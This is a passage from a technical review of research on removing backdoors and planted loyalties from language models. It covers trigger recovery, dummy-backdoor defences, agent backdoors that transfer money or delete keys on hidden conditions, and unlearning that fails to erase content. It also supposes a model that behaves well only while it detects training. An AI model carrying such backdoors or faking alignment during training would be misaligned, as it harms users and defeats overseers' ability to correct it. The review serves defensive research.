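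Prevention was more successful in practice. Concept ablation fine-tuning blocks the shared features while a model trains, so that training can't use them. On Qwen3-8B, this reduced the attack success rate from 95% to 3% for harmful requests and from 89% to 2% for the country backdoor. In the five other models, average scores on the MMLU exam stayed about the same or rose slightly. The defender needs neither the trigger nor the poisoned examples, but the method does not repair a model that already has a backdoor.

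The five shared features did not reliably control a backdoor that is more like a secret loyalty. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on data that linked the year 2027 with Israel, and it began to favour Israel in answers to unrelated questions that mentioned that year. The shared features did not become strongly active. Two other features did control the bias, but both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel-related content. The Vale assistant's favouritism might likewise depend on the features it uses to represent Vale, and suppressing them could leave it unable to answer an ordinary question about him.

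### Feature atlases

An auditor looking for such specific features has to pick them out from many thousands of normal ones. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, do this by first accounting for whatever the suspect has in common with other models. They train one set of features, the atlas, on four models at once. For a new model with activations *x*, they fit a linear map *D* that reconstructs *x* as well as possible from the atlas features *z*, and keep what is left over:

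*r* = *x* − *Dz*.

A second, smaller SAE trained on *r* then contains mostly what is unusual about the new model.

Wu and Che planted three objectives in each of two models: promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse, defending Ptolemy's theory of planetary motion, and advocating the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They compared transcripts that showed the objective with ones that did not, and ranked the leftover features by how much more active they were in the first group. A feature related to the planted objective came first in every run. With an ordinary SAE, the best match ranked about 12th on one of the models. The texts that most activated the top features included phrases such as "signature mousse cakes", so an auditor could identify the objective by reading them.

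The same features also suppressed it. Wu and Che combined the top six into one direction and subtracted it from the activations at every step of writing the answer. Averaged over the six cases, the share of answers showing the objective changed with the strength of the intervention:

| Strength | Answers showing the objective |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| −14 | 58.8% |
| −15 | 5.0% |
| −16 | 0% |

Applying the direction only while the model processed the prompt had no effect, even at a strength of −64.

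This is the strongest case in these experiments for one tool doing all three jobs, but it has limits. The auditor must already have transcripts in which the model shows the objective, so the method starts after detection. The comparison prompts also provide little evidence about side effects. The objective appeared in 0% of those answers both before and after the intervention, and the figure would have stayed at 0% even if the answers had become useless. Wu and Che warn that the intervention can make answers generic and call it "diagnostic rather than polished mitigation".

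Results were weaker on a bias that nobody had planted for the experiment. An unmodified Qwen model refused every question in one set of political prompts and gave a law-and-order slant to every answer in another. Suppressing a group of leftover features reduced these rates from 100% to 64% and 42%, respectively. Answers to 100 questions on subjects such as mathematics and cooking were essentially unchanged. This check makes the experiment a better test of side effects than the planted cases.

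### Is suppression at run time a repair?

The Gaperon result is the most convincing under a stricter metric, which measures whether the model goes back to normal. A reworded French reply is still French, so rewording can't be mistaken for success. After the strongest ablations, 89% of continuations were in English for prompts with the French trigger, and 97% for prompts with the German trigger. Measuring only the drop in French can still overstate success. Using another SAE cut French from 89% to 28% of continuations, but only 47% were in English and a quarter were in neither language. The program that identifies the language also doesn't check whether the English makes sense.

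In the fixed-refusal experiments in *Backdoor Attribution*, subtraction restored some good answers in both models, as did removing heads from Qwen, but removing heads from Llama restored almost none. The suppression figures from Mahmoud and colleagues, the drop to zero with feature atlases and the other results in *Backdoor Attribution* show that the planted behaviour can be made to disappear, but not that good answers replace it.

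These interventions happen while the model is running, but an engineer can make them permanent by setting some of an attention head's weights to zero, or by building the subtraction of a fixed vector into the model as an extra constant. The stronger reason to doubt that they count as remediation is that the definition requires the misbehaviour to stop on every input while the model's abilities survive. The researchers tested suppression mainly on triggers and behaviours they already knew. The clearest check on abilities was in the replication, which found that removing heads damaged them.

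Suppression can still protect users of a hosted model, much as an input filter does, for as long as the company keeps applying it. But if the suppression is separate from the weights and the company publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them also gets the backdoor.

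## Removal experiments: repair with and without knowing the trigger

A company that publishes its model's weights has to remove a backdoor from the weights, which usually means retraining the model. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), the best-known test of whether this works, tried three kinds of safety training on the backdoored Anthropic models described earlier. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate good answers, and reinforcement learning rewards it for good behaviour. In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that make the model misbehave, then train it to behave well on them. The backdoors could survive all three, and were most persistent in the largest models.

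Adversarial training could even hide a backdoor. The testers' prompts made the model misbehave without containing the real trigger, so training on them taught the model to distinguish the real trigger from near misses. The experiments with trigger fragments showed that a backdoor is easier to detect when near misses also set it off, so a failed repair can make the backdoor harder for an auditor to find.

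The simplest explanation for these failures is that the training never included the trigger. If so, defenders who know the trigger should do much better.

### Training a model to name its own trigger

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, get the trigger by training the backdoored model to state it. The defender has the poisoned training data and knows what the backdoor does, but doesn't know what sets it off. For a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, the method works like this:

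1. **Reverse the data.** Add a flipped copy of every training example, so that the model also learns to go from an answer to the question that led to it.
2. **Ask for guesses.** Show the model a harmful request and ask what trigger would make it comply. Collect eight guesses per request.
3. **Score the guesses.** Add each guess to ten harmful requests, and count how many of them a frozen copy of the model answers.
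4. **Reinforce the good ones.** Train the model to make high-scoring guesses more often, and keep the best in a store for reuse.
5. **Repair.** Add the five best guesses to harmful requests, pair these with refusals, and fine-tune on about 1,000 such examples along with the original data.

The score for a guess is

*R* = (*A* + *AB*) / 2,

where *A* is the share of the ten requests on which the guess works and *B* rewards short guesses. *B* is 1 for a single token and falls by 0.025 for each extra token, up to 20. A five-token guess that works on eight of ten requests has *A* = 0.8 and *B* = 0.9, so it scores 0.76. A short guess that never works scores 0.

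Before step 4, the guesses shared almost nothing with the planted triggers. Afterwards, their average overlap with the trigger ranged from 0.54 to 1.00 across five backdoors, where 1.00 is a perfect match. The improvement was sudden in four of the five cases. One model, whose trigger was "SUDO", first made guesses such as "fake weight loss drug", then "SUDO politicalcandidateontp", and finally "SUDO".

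Shen and colleagues also ran the repair with triggers from two worse sources, the model's guesses before reinforcement and the gradient search GCG. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) before and after repair. The backdoors were in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, except for the insecure-code one, which was in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

| Backdoor | Before repair | Trigger from the trained model | Guesses before reinforcement | Trigger from GCG |
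|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests | 79.4% | 4.7% | 71.5% | 73.9% |
| Ignores its standing instructions | 85.4% | 4.9% | 86.5% | 69.7% |
| Answers harmful requests, learned from harmless-looking data | 67.3% | 5.1% | 68.3% | 49.4% |
| Writes gibberish | 100% | 4.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Writes insecure code | 53.6% | 0% | 39.1% | 36.4% |

This is close to an ideal test of whether attribution helps repair, because the repair method stays the same and only the trigger changes. The last two columns report adversarial training of the kind that failed in *Sleeper Agents*, which achieves little with the wrong strings.

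Repair can work without the exact trigger. The attacker's trigger for the gibberish backdoor was a symbol repeated ten times. The model output only five repetitions, but repair with this shorter version still worked.

The repaired models kept their scores on general knowledge and coding tests, and some improved. They did worse on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. The score fell from 87% to 70% for the model with the backdoor learned from harmless-looking data, and from 70% to 59% for the one with the backdoor that makes it ignore standing instructions.

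The main limitation is that step 1 needs the poisoned examples. Reinforcement failed when Shen and colleagues skipped that step. Someone who downloads a model from the internet doesn't have those examples. A developer does, but searching the data directly for suspicious conversations, as Lamerton and Roger did, would probably take less work.

### Catching the trigger as it arrives

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, take the trigger from a user's prompt instead. Masked diffusion models start with an answer made entirely of blanks and fill in many of them at once. They can fill in blanks in the prompt too, and the method, UNMASK, uses this ability to test each token:

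1. Blank out the token and measure how much the model's predictions for the answer change. This is the token's influence.
2. Compare *c*, the probability the model gives the token when it sees the rest of the prompt, with *m*, the probability when the whole prompt is blank. The token's independence is *m* / (*m* + *c*).
3. Multiply the two scores. If the highest product in the prompt is above a threshold, flag the prompt and treat that token as the trigger.
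4. Use the token to repair the model.

Suppose a user asks about the weather in London and the prompt also contains the trigger "sudo". Both words influence the answer. The rest of the question raises the probability of "London" from, say, *m* = 0.001 to *c* = 0.099, so its independence is only 0.01. It lowers the probability of "sudo" from, say, *m* = 0.004 to *c* = 0.001, so the independence of "sudo" is 0.8. Multiplying influence by independence therefore singles out "sudo".

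The repair in step 4 needs neither a clean reference model nor correct answers, because the backdoored model already behaves well without the trigger. Wang and colleagues freeze a copy of it as a teacher, *T*, and train a student, *S*, to minimise

KL(*T*(*x*) ‖ *S*(*x* + trigger)) + KL(*T*(*x*) ‖ *S*(*x*)),

where KL measures how far two sets of predictions differ. The first term teaches the student to ignore the trigger, and the second keeps its ordinary answers the same.

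Wang and colleagues tested 40 backdoored models, built from four original models with two kinds of attack. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean prompts, UNMASK caught 99.3% of prompts with a trigger and identified the right token more than 99% of the time. Repair with 512 clean prompts cut the average attack success rate (ASR) from 95% to 1%. Average answer quality barely changed, from 3.57 to 3.56 on a five-point scale, though in one setting it fell from 3.76 to 3.38. Backdoors that bypass safety training were the hardest to remove, with an ASR of 4% to 5% after repair.

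The main results don't include any repair attempted without knowing the trigger, so they don't show how much that knowledge helped. But both attacks' developers had found that fine-tuning on clean data left their backdoors intact, which suggests that knowing the trigger helped a lot.

UNMASK detects, attributes and fixes misbehaviour in sequence, with each step using the result of the one before, which is hard to reconcile with the transfer claim. But it can't start until someone sends a prompt that contains the trigger, and it looks for individual tokens. A Vale supporter's extreme views are spread across a whole message and fit its context, so probably no single word would stand out.

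### Searching the activations instead of the text

Latent adversarial training, which dates from 2024, tries to do without the trigger. Whatever the trigger is, it must act by changing the model's activations, so the defender searches for harmful changes directly and trains the model to resist them:

min<sub>θ</sub> max<sub>‖δ‖ ≤ ε</sub> *L*(θ, *h* + δ).

Here *h* is the activations, δ is the change made to them, ε is the largest change allowed, and *L* is how badly a model with weights θ behaves. The inner search finds the worst δ, and the outer training adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well despite it. The method depends on some of these changes resembling the one the trigger causes.

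BEEAR, which Zeng and colleagues published in the same year, works similarly. To remove a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, it searches for a change in one layer that makes the model begin its reply with "Sure", trains the model to refuse despite that change, and repeats.

When Shen and colleagues tried BEEAR on their five backdoors, the remaining ASR ranged from 0.5% to 48%. The two best results came with large drops in other test scores. XSTest fell from 70% to 11% in the model that ignored its standing instructions, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, fell from 40% to 12% in the gibberish model. The search can settle on changes unrelated to the trigger, and training against those can damage the model while leaving the backdoor in place.

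### Does removing one backdoor weaken the others?

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* suggests another way to reach an unknown trigger. The experiment had three steps:

1. Continue a model's pretraining on web text that contains eight backdoors. Two switch the language to French or German, two make the text positive or negative, two force upper or lower case, and two produce "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".
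2. Remove one of them by training on text in which its trigger appears but the normal text simply continues.
3. Measure the ASR of the other seven, and compare it with a control model that saw only clean text in step 2.

In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor also suppressed the French one. The control model kept its backdoors, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the result. But removing other kinds of backdoor hardly affected the two fixed-sentence backdoors, whose attack success rates stayed close to 100%.

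The effect also occurred between backdoors introduced at different stages of training. In the Gaperon models, removing either of the two language backdoors introduced during pretraining also removed the other. In the 8-billion-parameter version, removing the lower-case backdoor, which the researchers had added later, weakened both language backdoors.

To explain the pattern, the study measures how much each removal changes each component of the model on prompts with a given trigger. If *d*<sub>*b*</sub>(*l*) is the change in component *l* when the training targets backdoor *b* itself, and *d*<sub>*b*′</sub>(*l*) is the change when it targets another backdoor *b*′, the distance between the two removals is

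Σ<sub>*l*</sub> |*d*<sub>*b*′</sub>(*l*) − *d*<sub>*b*</sub>(*l*)|.

The smaller the distance, the more of backdoor *b* disappeared, with rank correlations of about 0.70 to 0.95 across the six models. The distance explains the results well, but a defender facing an unknown backdoor can't calculate it, because that requires both the trigger for *b* and a successful removal of *b*.

Nearly all the triggers were three rare words in a row, so the models may partly have learned to ignore strings of that kind. Only one test used a different form of trigger, a row of ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one, though removing the emoji one noticeably weakened the French one. Qwen3-1.7B fell from 60.3 to about 54 on MMLU, although the study describes abilities as staying within half a point of the original models. Almost all of that loss came from the extra pretraining,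 since the control model fell just as far, and removal lowered the score by less than a point.

### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

If removing one backdoor weakens others, a defender can plant one for the purpose. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, do this for backdoors that unlock harmful answers:

1. Choose a trigger, such as "BadMagic". Train the suspect model to answer 200 harmful requests that contain it, and to refuse 200 that don't.
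2. Train the model to refuse 200 harmful requests that contain "BadMagic".

On a single GPU, this took less than nine minutes for each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

They had a reason to expect it to work. For a trigger *t*, they averaged the change it makes to the activations *h* over many prompts *x*:

Δ(*t*) = average of [*h*(*x* with *t*) − *h*(*x*)].

In the middle and later layers, the changes that two triggers of the same type made to the activations had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. For triggers of different types, such as a word and a writing style, it was often 0.6 to 0.8. Similar answers don't fully explain this, because a GCG jailbreak string that produced nearly the same answers changed the activations in a less similar way, though that comparison used only 16 prompts.

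The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The numbers in brackets are scores out of ten for the helpfulness of ordinary answers. The defender doesn't know the trigger in any column.

| Hidden trigger | No repair | Training on refusals only | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random string | 84% (5.3) | 58% (5.4) | 8% (1.6) | 1% (5.4) |
| Shakespearean style | 93% (5.2) | 88% (5.4) | 59% (4.7) | 7% (5.4) |
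| A sentence structure | 78% (5.0) | 24% (5.3) | 16% (4.6) | 2% (5.2) |

Iwahana and colleagues mostly used default settings, so a better-tuned BEEAR might do less damage. Even so, the dummy backdoor performed far better. It also left an ASR of at most 3% in Qwen and 1% in Mistral, although Mistral's helpfulness fell from about 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2.

A model can have a low ASR and still give bad answers, as the reworded refusals in the *Backdoor Attribution* experiments showed, so the most convincing test uses school mathematics and measures accuracy. The hidden backdoor made the models give wrong answers. The defender mixed the dummy backdoor into the original training data and removed it afterwards. With the hidden trigger present, accuracy rose from 2% to 70.5% in Llama, from 1% to 77.5% in Qwen and from 0.5% to 46% in Mistral. On ordinary problems, Llama also improved slightly,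 but Qwen lost 4 points and Mistral lost 8.

The method mostly fails when the dummy backdoor does something different from the hidden one. Iwahana and colleagues planted a dummy backdoor that makes the model insult the user, hoping that removing it would also remove a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers. The attack success rate fell from 80% to 62% in Llama and from 83% to 48% in Qwen, but didn't fall at all in Mistral. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger but does need some idea of what the attacker wanted.

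Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, aim to do without either. They train the model on extra data, then make it unlearn that data, and report an attack success rate of about 1% afterwards. They also detect existing backdoors by planting a new one, because a model that already has a backdoor picks up another more easily than a clean model does. This test requires a clean model for comparison.

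The first version of the unlearning step removed backdoors but also damaged the model's watermark, a secret trigger and response that the owner had planted to prove ownership. Preserving the watermark required a gentler version. Watermarks and backdoors both rely on a secret trigger, so they are hard to distinguish without knowing which trigger to look for.

### Agents that act on a hidden condition

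Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested planting and removing backdoors in a model that can use tools, such as a bank account or a file system. Their backdoors are closer to the Vale assistant's because many of the triggers are conditions, such as the user being in Reykjavik, connecting from a certain range of internet addresses, or writing in French. When triggered, the model takes a harmful action, such as transferring money or deleting a folder of security keys. Every experiment used Qwen3-8B.

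The defender knows neither the trigger nor the action, and plants a second backdoor that differs in both. Of 115 attempts, this second backdoor took hold in 100. The original backdoor then met one of four fates:

- In 56 cases it disappeared.
- In 19 the model still recognised the original trigger but no longer carried out the original action. In eight of these, the trigger now usually set off the defender's action instead.
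- In 10 it partly survived.
- In 15 it still worked.

A defender who stopped after the first step could end up with a model that has a new harmful response to a trigger nobody knows. The second step is to train the model to behave normally when the defender's own trigger appears. After that, the original backdoor's ASR was below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. This figure makes the result look better than it is, because the sample contained relatively few original backdoors that had survived the first step.

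The original backdoors were always at least weakened when the defender's trigger was of the same type, for instance when both were languages. This would help a defender who knew only the type of trigger. However, Huang and colleagues had trained the model to announce each trigger with a set phrase, such as "Language trigger detected!", and triggers of the same type shared a phrase. The shared phrase may be what linked them, and a real attacker would have no reason to include one.

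An attacker can also make removal harder. When Huang and colleagues planted two to four backdoors together, the defender's new backdoor erased each of them only 36% of the time. How the attacker writes the poisoned examples also affects removal. The researchers took five backdoors that had survived at 54% to 77% and retrained them using examples from a different AI model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but planting a second backdoor erased four of the five.

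Removal did little harm to the agents' performance on ordinary tasks. The unmodified model completed only 50% to 69% of these tasks, depending on the type, and the repaired models stayed in roughly the same range.

The repair changes the model's behaviour more than its internal response to the trigger. In one repaired model, Huang and colleagues translated the activations in each layer into the words they made more likely. The model did the user's task normally, but words related to the old trigger still appeared in the middle layers. Such traces matter if later training can revive the behaviour, a question unlearning researchers have tested directly.

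### How much is the trigger worth?

| What the defender knows | Source | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effect and a recovered trigger | Shen and colleagues | 54–100% | 0–5% |
| The trigger, from a user's prompt | Wang and colleagues | 87–100% | 0–5% |
| The effect, but not the trigger | Iwahana and colleagues | 55–93% | 0–7% |
| Neither, with a dummy that has a different effect | Iwahana and colleagues | 80–83% | 48–84% |

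Experiments by Shen and colleagues show that knowing the trigger clearly improves a repair when everything else stays the same. But a defender who knows only the effect can do about as well by planting a dummy with the same effect. The small differences between the first three rows mean little, because the studies used different models, attacks and tests.

So repair seems to need part of an attribution, either what sets the behaviour off or what it does. The agent experiments and *BackFlush* suggest that a defender can sometimes do without both, but in the agent experiments the outcome was then much less predictable. This link between attribution and repair counts strongly against the claim that progress on one job does little for the next. It also weakens the claim that repair is the hardest job, since defenders who knew a short, fixed trigger needed only modest fine-tuning.

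Knowing the trigger also lets the defender check the repair, an advantage these scores don't capture. Iwahana and colleagues could measure the ASR of the "unknown" trigger because they had planted it. A real defender who removes a dummy backdoor can see that the dummy is gone but can't tell whether the original is gone too. Oblivious defence avoids this problem with a proof, but only for tasks with the right mathematical structure.

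The check is also limited by its sample size. Iwahana and colleagues measured the attack success rate (ASR) for harmful answers on 99 requests, and a result of 0 out of 99 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, even for the trigger they tested.

### Loyalties with no trigger

Every backdoor in these experiments has a trigger, and none is a loyalty. The closest to a loyalty are those triggered by a writing style, a language or a place. They show that a repair can work when the trigger isn't a fixed string, but the model still behaves well when the trigger is absent, and the attacker still wants one particular kind of response.

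The Vale assistant has the first of these properties, so a defender who knew both the principal and the condition could adapt the teacher-and-student repair. The teacher would receive an extreme message supporting another politician, which it handles properly, and the student would learn to respond the same way when the message supports Vale. This seems promising, though the studies above did not try it. The black-box audits suggest that identifying the principal and the condition would be much harder than the repair.

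Planting a dummy loyalty to some other politician looks less promising. The dummy method works when two backdoors change the activations in similar ways, but *LoyalLens* found that the direction for one principal did not work for another. If favouring Vale and favouring someone else are different tasks to the model, removing the dummy loyalty may leave the loyalty to Vale largely intact.

The assumptions of these methods fail for a broad loyalty, in which the model looks for chances to help Vale in everything it does. There is no trigger *t* to add to a prompt, so Δ(*t*) is undefined. The defender also can't count on the model to be a trustworthy teacher under any condition, so good answers would have to come from people or another model.

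However, ordinary safety training might work better on such a loyalty than on a sleeper agent. Sleeper agents can keep their backdoors because the training never includes the trigger. A loyalty that affects every task would also affect the training tasks, where the developer could correct it. The exception is a model that judges when it is safe to act, because if it can detect that it is in training, it can behave well until the training ends.

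## Unlearning experiments: is a removed behaviour gone?

In unlearning experiments, the defender starts with examples of exactly what the model should lose, whereas a defender removing a backdoor usually has to work out part of what to remove. Any difficulty that remains in unlearning therefore comes from the repair itself. Most of these experiments remove knowledge, such as facts about dangerous biology or the lives of fictional authors, and only a few remove a behaviour.

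### How unlearning works

The defender needs a forget set, which contains examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, which contains examples of what it should keep. One of the simplest methods, gradient difference, trains the model to minimise

−*L*<sub>forget</sub> + *L*<sub>retain</sub>,

where each *L* measures how badly the model predicts the text in that set. Training makes the forget set less and less likely. It can also ruin the model, because the first term can keep falling forever.

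Negative preference optimisation (NPO) sets a limit. If *r* is the probability of an unwanted answer divided by its probability in the original model, and β is a constant, the forget term becomes

(2/β) log(1 + *r*<sup>β</sup>).

With β = 1, cutting *r* from 1 to 0.01 lowers this term from 1.39 to 0.02, and pushing further gains almost nothing.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the activations instead. If *h* is an activation on forget-set text and *h*′ one on retain-set text, RMU minimises

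‖*h* − *c***u**‖² + α‖*h*′ − *h*′<sub>original</sub>‖²,

where **u** is a random direction and *c* and α are constants. This scrambles the model's processing of the forget set and leaves the rest roughly as it was.

Distillation adds a step. The defender first applies an unlearning method, then trains a fresh network to copy the treated model's outputs.

All these methods change the model's weights. *K-Bench* (2026) contrasts them with methods that act only while the model runs, like the feature suppression described earlier. Changing the weights can badly damage a model's general abilities. Run-time methods preserve those abilities but may leave the unwanted content intact in the weights.

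Researchers usually measure success with one test for each set. The forget score should fall to chance, which is 25% on four-option questions, and the retain score should stay where it was. For dangerous knowledge, the usual forget test is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. The retain test is often MMLU.

### A model that only seems to forget

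If a model scores at chance on questions about what it was trained to forget, the information may be gone from its weights, or the model may still hold it without using it.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) explain their definition of removal using the example of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed the answer only if the final weights would be the same if the other year were correct. Formally, the mutual information *I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) must be zero, where θ is the original weights, *U* is the unlearning process and *Y* is the answer.

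Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so the researchers test whether unlearned facts are still hidden in the weights. They divide the forget set into five groups, chosen so that knowing the facts in some groups doesn't help anyone guess those in the others. They unlearn all five groups, retrain the model briefly on four, and test it on the fifth. The retraining can't teach the model the facts in the fifth group, so any that come back must have stayed in the weights after unlearning.

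Each group had 157 questions. Suppose a model gives these results on the fifth group:

| Model | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| After unlearning | 39 of 157 | 25% |
| After unlearning and retraining | 99 of 157 | 63% |
| Original model, given the same retraining | 112 of 157 | 71% |

After unlearning, the model does no better than guessing, but retraining restores most of what it had lost. Deeb and Roger's recovery rate divides the second score by the third, which gives 99/112, or 88%. This measure doesn't allow for guessing, since a model that retained none of the knowledge would still score 39/112, or 35%. If we subtract the 39 correct answers expected from guessing from both numbers, the model has recovered 60 of 73 answers, or 82%.

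In Deeb and Roger's experiments, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method they tried on facts from pretraining, as long as unlearning lowered the model's retain accuracy by no more than 5%. Forget accuracy was still high after retraining even when more aggressive unlearning with RMU had lowered retain accuracy to 25%.

The researchers also checked that the test can detect knowledge that remains in a model after unlearning. They taught a model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, which left the first half unchanged. Accuracy on the birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. A low recovery rate is harder to interpret, because if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not recover the others.

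### What brings the content back

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) varied the strength of unlearning and the data used for retraining. The table shows accuracy in a 6-billion-parameter model before unlearning, after unlearning, and after retraining.

| Unlearning | Retraining data | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the loss, moderate | Forget set | 78.9% → 9.1% → 80.0% | 65.5% → 6.2% → 65.0% |
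| Raising the loss, aggressive | Forget set | 78.9% → 0% → 2.1% | 65.5% → 0% → 1.8% |
| Changing selected weights | Half of the retain set | 78.9% → 37.8% → 46.9% | 65.5% → 55.9% → 58.3% |
| Changing selected weights, stronger | Unrelated text | 78.9% → 27.8% → 31.5% | 65.5% → 51.4% → 53.5% |

With moderate unlearning, the return to 80% may not show that the model had kept the content, because retraining on the forget set could have taught it the same content again. Retain accuracy is better evidence. It also returned to normal, although the retraining data did not include the retain set, so the model had probably kept most of what it knew.

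Aggressive unlearning erased the target content along with everything else. Changing only the most influential weights came closest to targeted erasure, and Xu and colleagues call that result "seemingly irreversible". But they did not retrain those models on the forget set, although doing so restored content fastest in their other experiments. Even after retraining on other data, the models scored 7 to 12 points lower on the retain set than before unlearning.

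Unlearned content can also return by accident when someone fine-tunes the model on harmless data. Earlier work attributed this to the data being on a similar topic to the unlearned content. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that similar sentence form matters more. They made a model forget the full names of several invented authors, then fine-tuned it on one of two datasets. The first asked other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The second asked for the full names of different authors, in much the same words as the forgotten questions.

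The second dataset consistently brought back more of the forgotten names. In one setting it needed only a few updates, while the dataset about the same authors recovered nothing even after long training. Yoon and colleagues also reran an earlier benchmark whose results had suggested that topic mattered, this time training on each dataset for the same number of steps, and most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. For forgotten Harry Potter trivia, meaningless filler text brought back about as much as passages about Harry Potter. Paraphrasing the forget set into many sentence forms before unlearning made the removal more durable.

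Compressing a model can also bring back what unlearning removed. Developers often shrink models by quantization, which rounds the weights to fewer possible values. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.31 to 0.34 and quantization rounds to the nearest tenth, both values become 0.3 and the change is lost. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found this kind of recovery in extensive experiments and proposed making larger changes to the weights. The method in *KUDA* (2026) kept hazardous knowledge suppressed after rounding to 8 or 4 bits, though the model lost some general ability at 4 bits.

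Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, look for leftovers without retraining. They copy activations from the unlearned model into the original while it processes a forgotten fact, and measure how far the log-probability of the right answer drops. They then repeat this with activations from a model that never saw the forget set. Added up over the layers that carry the fact, the score is roughly

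drop with the unlearned model / drop with the model that never saw the fact.

If the drops are 1 and 4, the score is 0.25, so most of the knowledge is still readable. The score separated models trained with the forget set from those trained without it, with an AUROC of 0.97. The best measure based on outputs alone reached 0.95 but was far less stable when the models were retrained. However, the score requires a model trained without the forget set. Developers rarely have one, and any who did could use it instead of the unlearned model.

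### Does suppression count as a repair?

The definition of remediation covers every input but not later training, so suppression could in principle be enough for a company that hosts its model and never changes the weights. But companies fine-tune and compress their models, and people who download the weights can do the same.

Suppression also tends to miss some inputs. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) trained a small Llama model in English to unlearn a simple fact. The effect was about half as strong in languages with similar words, and weak in Russian and Portuguese. A company that removed the Vale behaviour only in English might therefore leave much of it in place for users of other languages.

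These results are good evidence that repair is hard in its own right, because most methods failed even though the defenders knew exactly what to erase. Removing a backdoor with a known trigger looked much easier, but that may partly reflect a lower standard. A low attack success rate just after a repair does not show whether later training would revive the backdoor.

### Starting again with a fresh network

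Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, show that a model's outputs can reveal little about what it has retained. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model until its outputs in both languages almost exactly matched the oracle's. When later retrained on Korean, it still learned the language much faster than the oracle did. A fresh network trained to copy the oracle learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. A second experiment, in which the unwanted skill was multiplication and division, gave the same results.

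Real developers have no oracle, so they would have to use an unlearned model as the teacher. This worked too. Students of models treated with gradient difference, RMU or a method that makes outputs uninformative all relearned more slowly than their teachers, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen the unwanted data. This is probably because a student learns only from the teacher's outputs, so it doesn't pick up whatever remains in the teacher but no longer shows in those outputs.

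Training a new network from scratch is expensive. The cheaper version, UNDO, damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ<sub>damaged</sub> = (1 − α)θ<sub>unlearned</sub> + αβ*N*,

where *N* is random noise, β sets its size, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old model is lost. A higher α makes the removal harder to reverse but takes more computing power. At its strongest, UNDO matched retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60–80% of the computing power, and the developer had to label only 0.01% of the data.

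UNDO was less convincing on a pretrained model with 2 billion parameters. It made WMDP knowledge harder to relearn, but MMLU scores fell by about 5%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee, Foote and colleagues suspect that they distilled too briefly, using only 0.015% as much data as the original training set. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) also aims for removal that can't be reversed. Among other measures, it restricts which parts of the model unlearning can change, and it reports clear gains over earlier methods.

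The most durable results come from never teaching the model the content. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models after filtering out text on hazardous biology. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents, with no visible loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, over ten times more than models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid those safeguards but left the filtered models unchanged.

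Filtering training data can't stop a model from using information that someone puts in the prompt. Using filtering to fix an existing model also requires training a replacement, which is a very expensive way to remove one fault.

Retraining the Vale assistant could take much less effort. If the company traces the loyalty to the contractor's batch, and the batch was added during fine-tuning, it can return to the version from just before and fine-tune again without that batch. This would work even if the conversations looked innocent, because the company would remove everything from that supplier. In that case, finding the source of the misbehaviour would be most of the work of fixing it.

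### From facts to loyalties

There is reason to doubt that unlearning methods built to remove facts will also remove a loyalty, which is a disposition. *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers use the term "machine unlearning", warns that training examples can leave behind general habits and triggered behaviours, which may survive even when the model no longer reproduces the examples.

Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, tried to remove toxic language from four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A method designed to remove dangerous knowledge reduced toxicity by only 2–3%. A method designed to remove toxicity, which acts on a separate direction in each of several layers, reduced it by 6–24%, leaving most of it in place.

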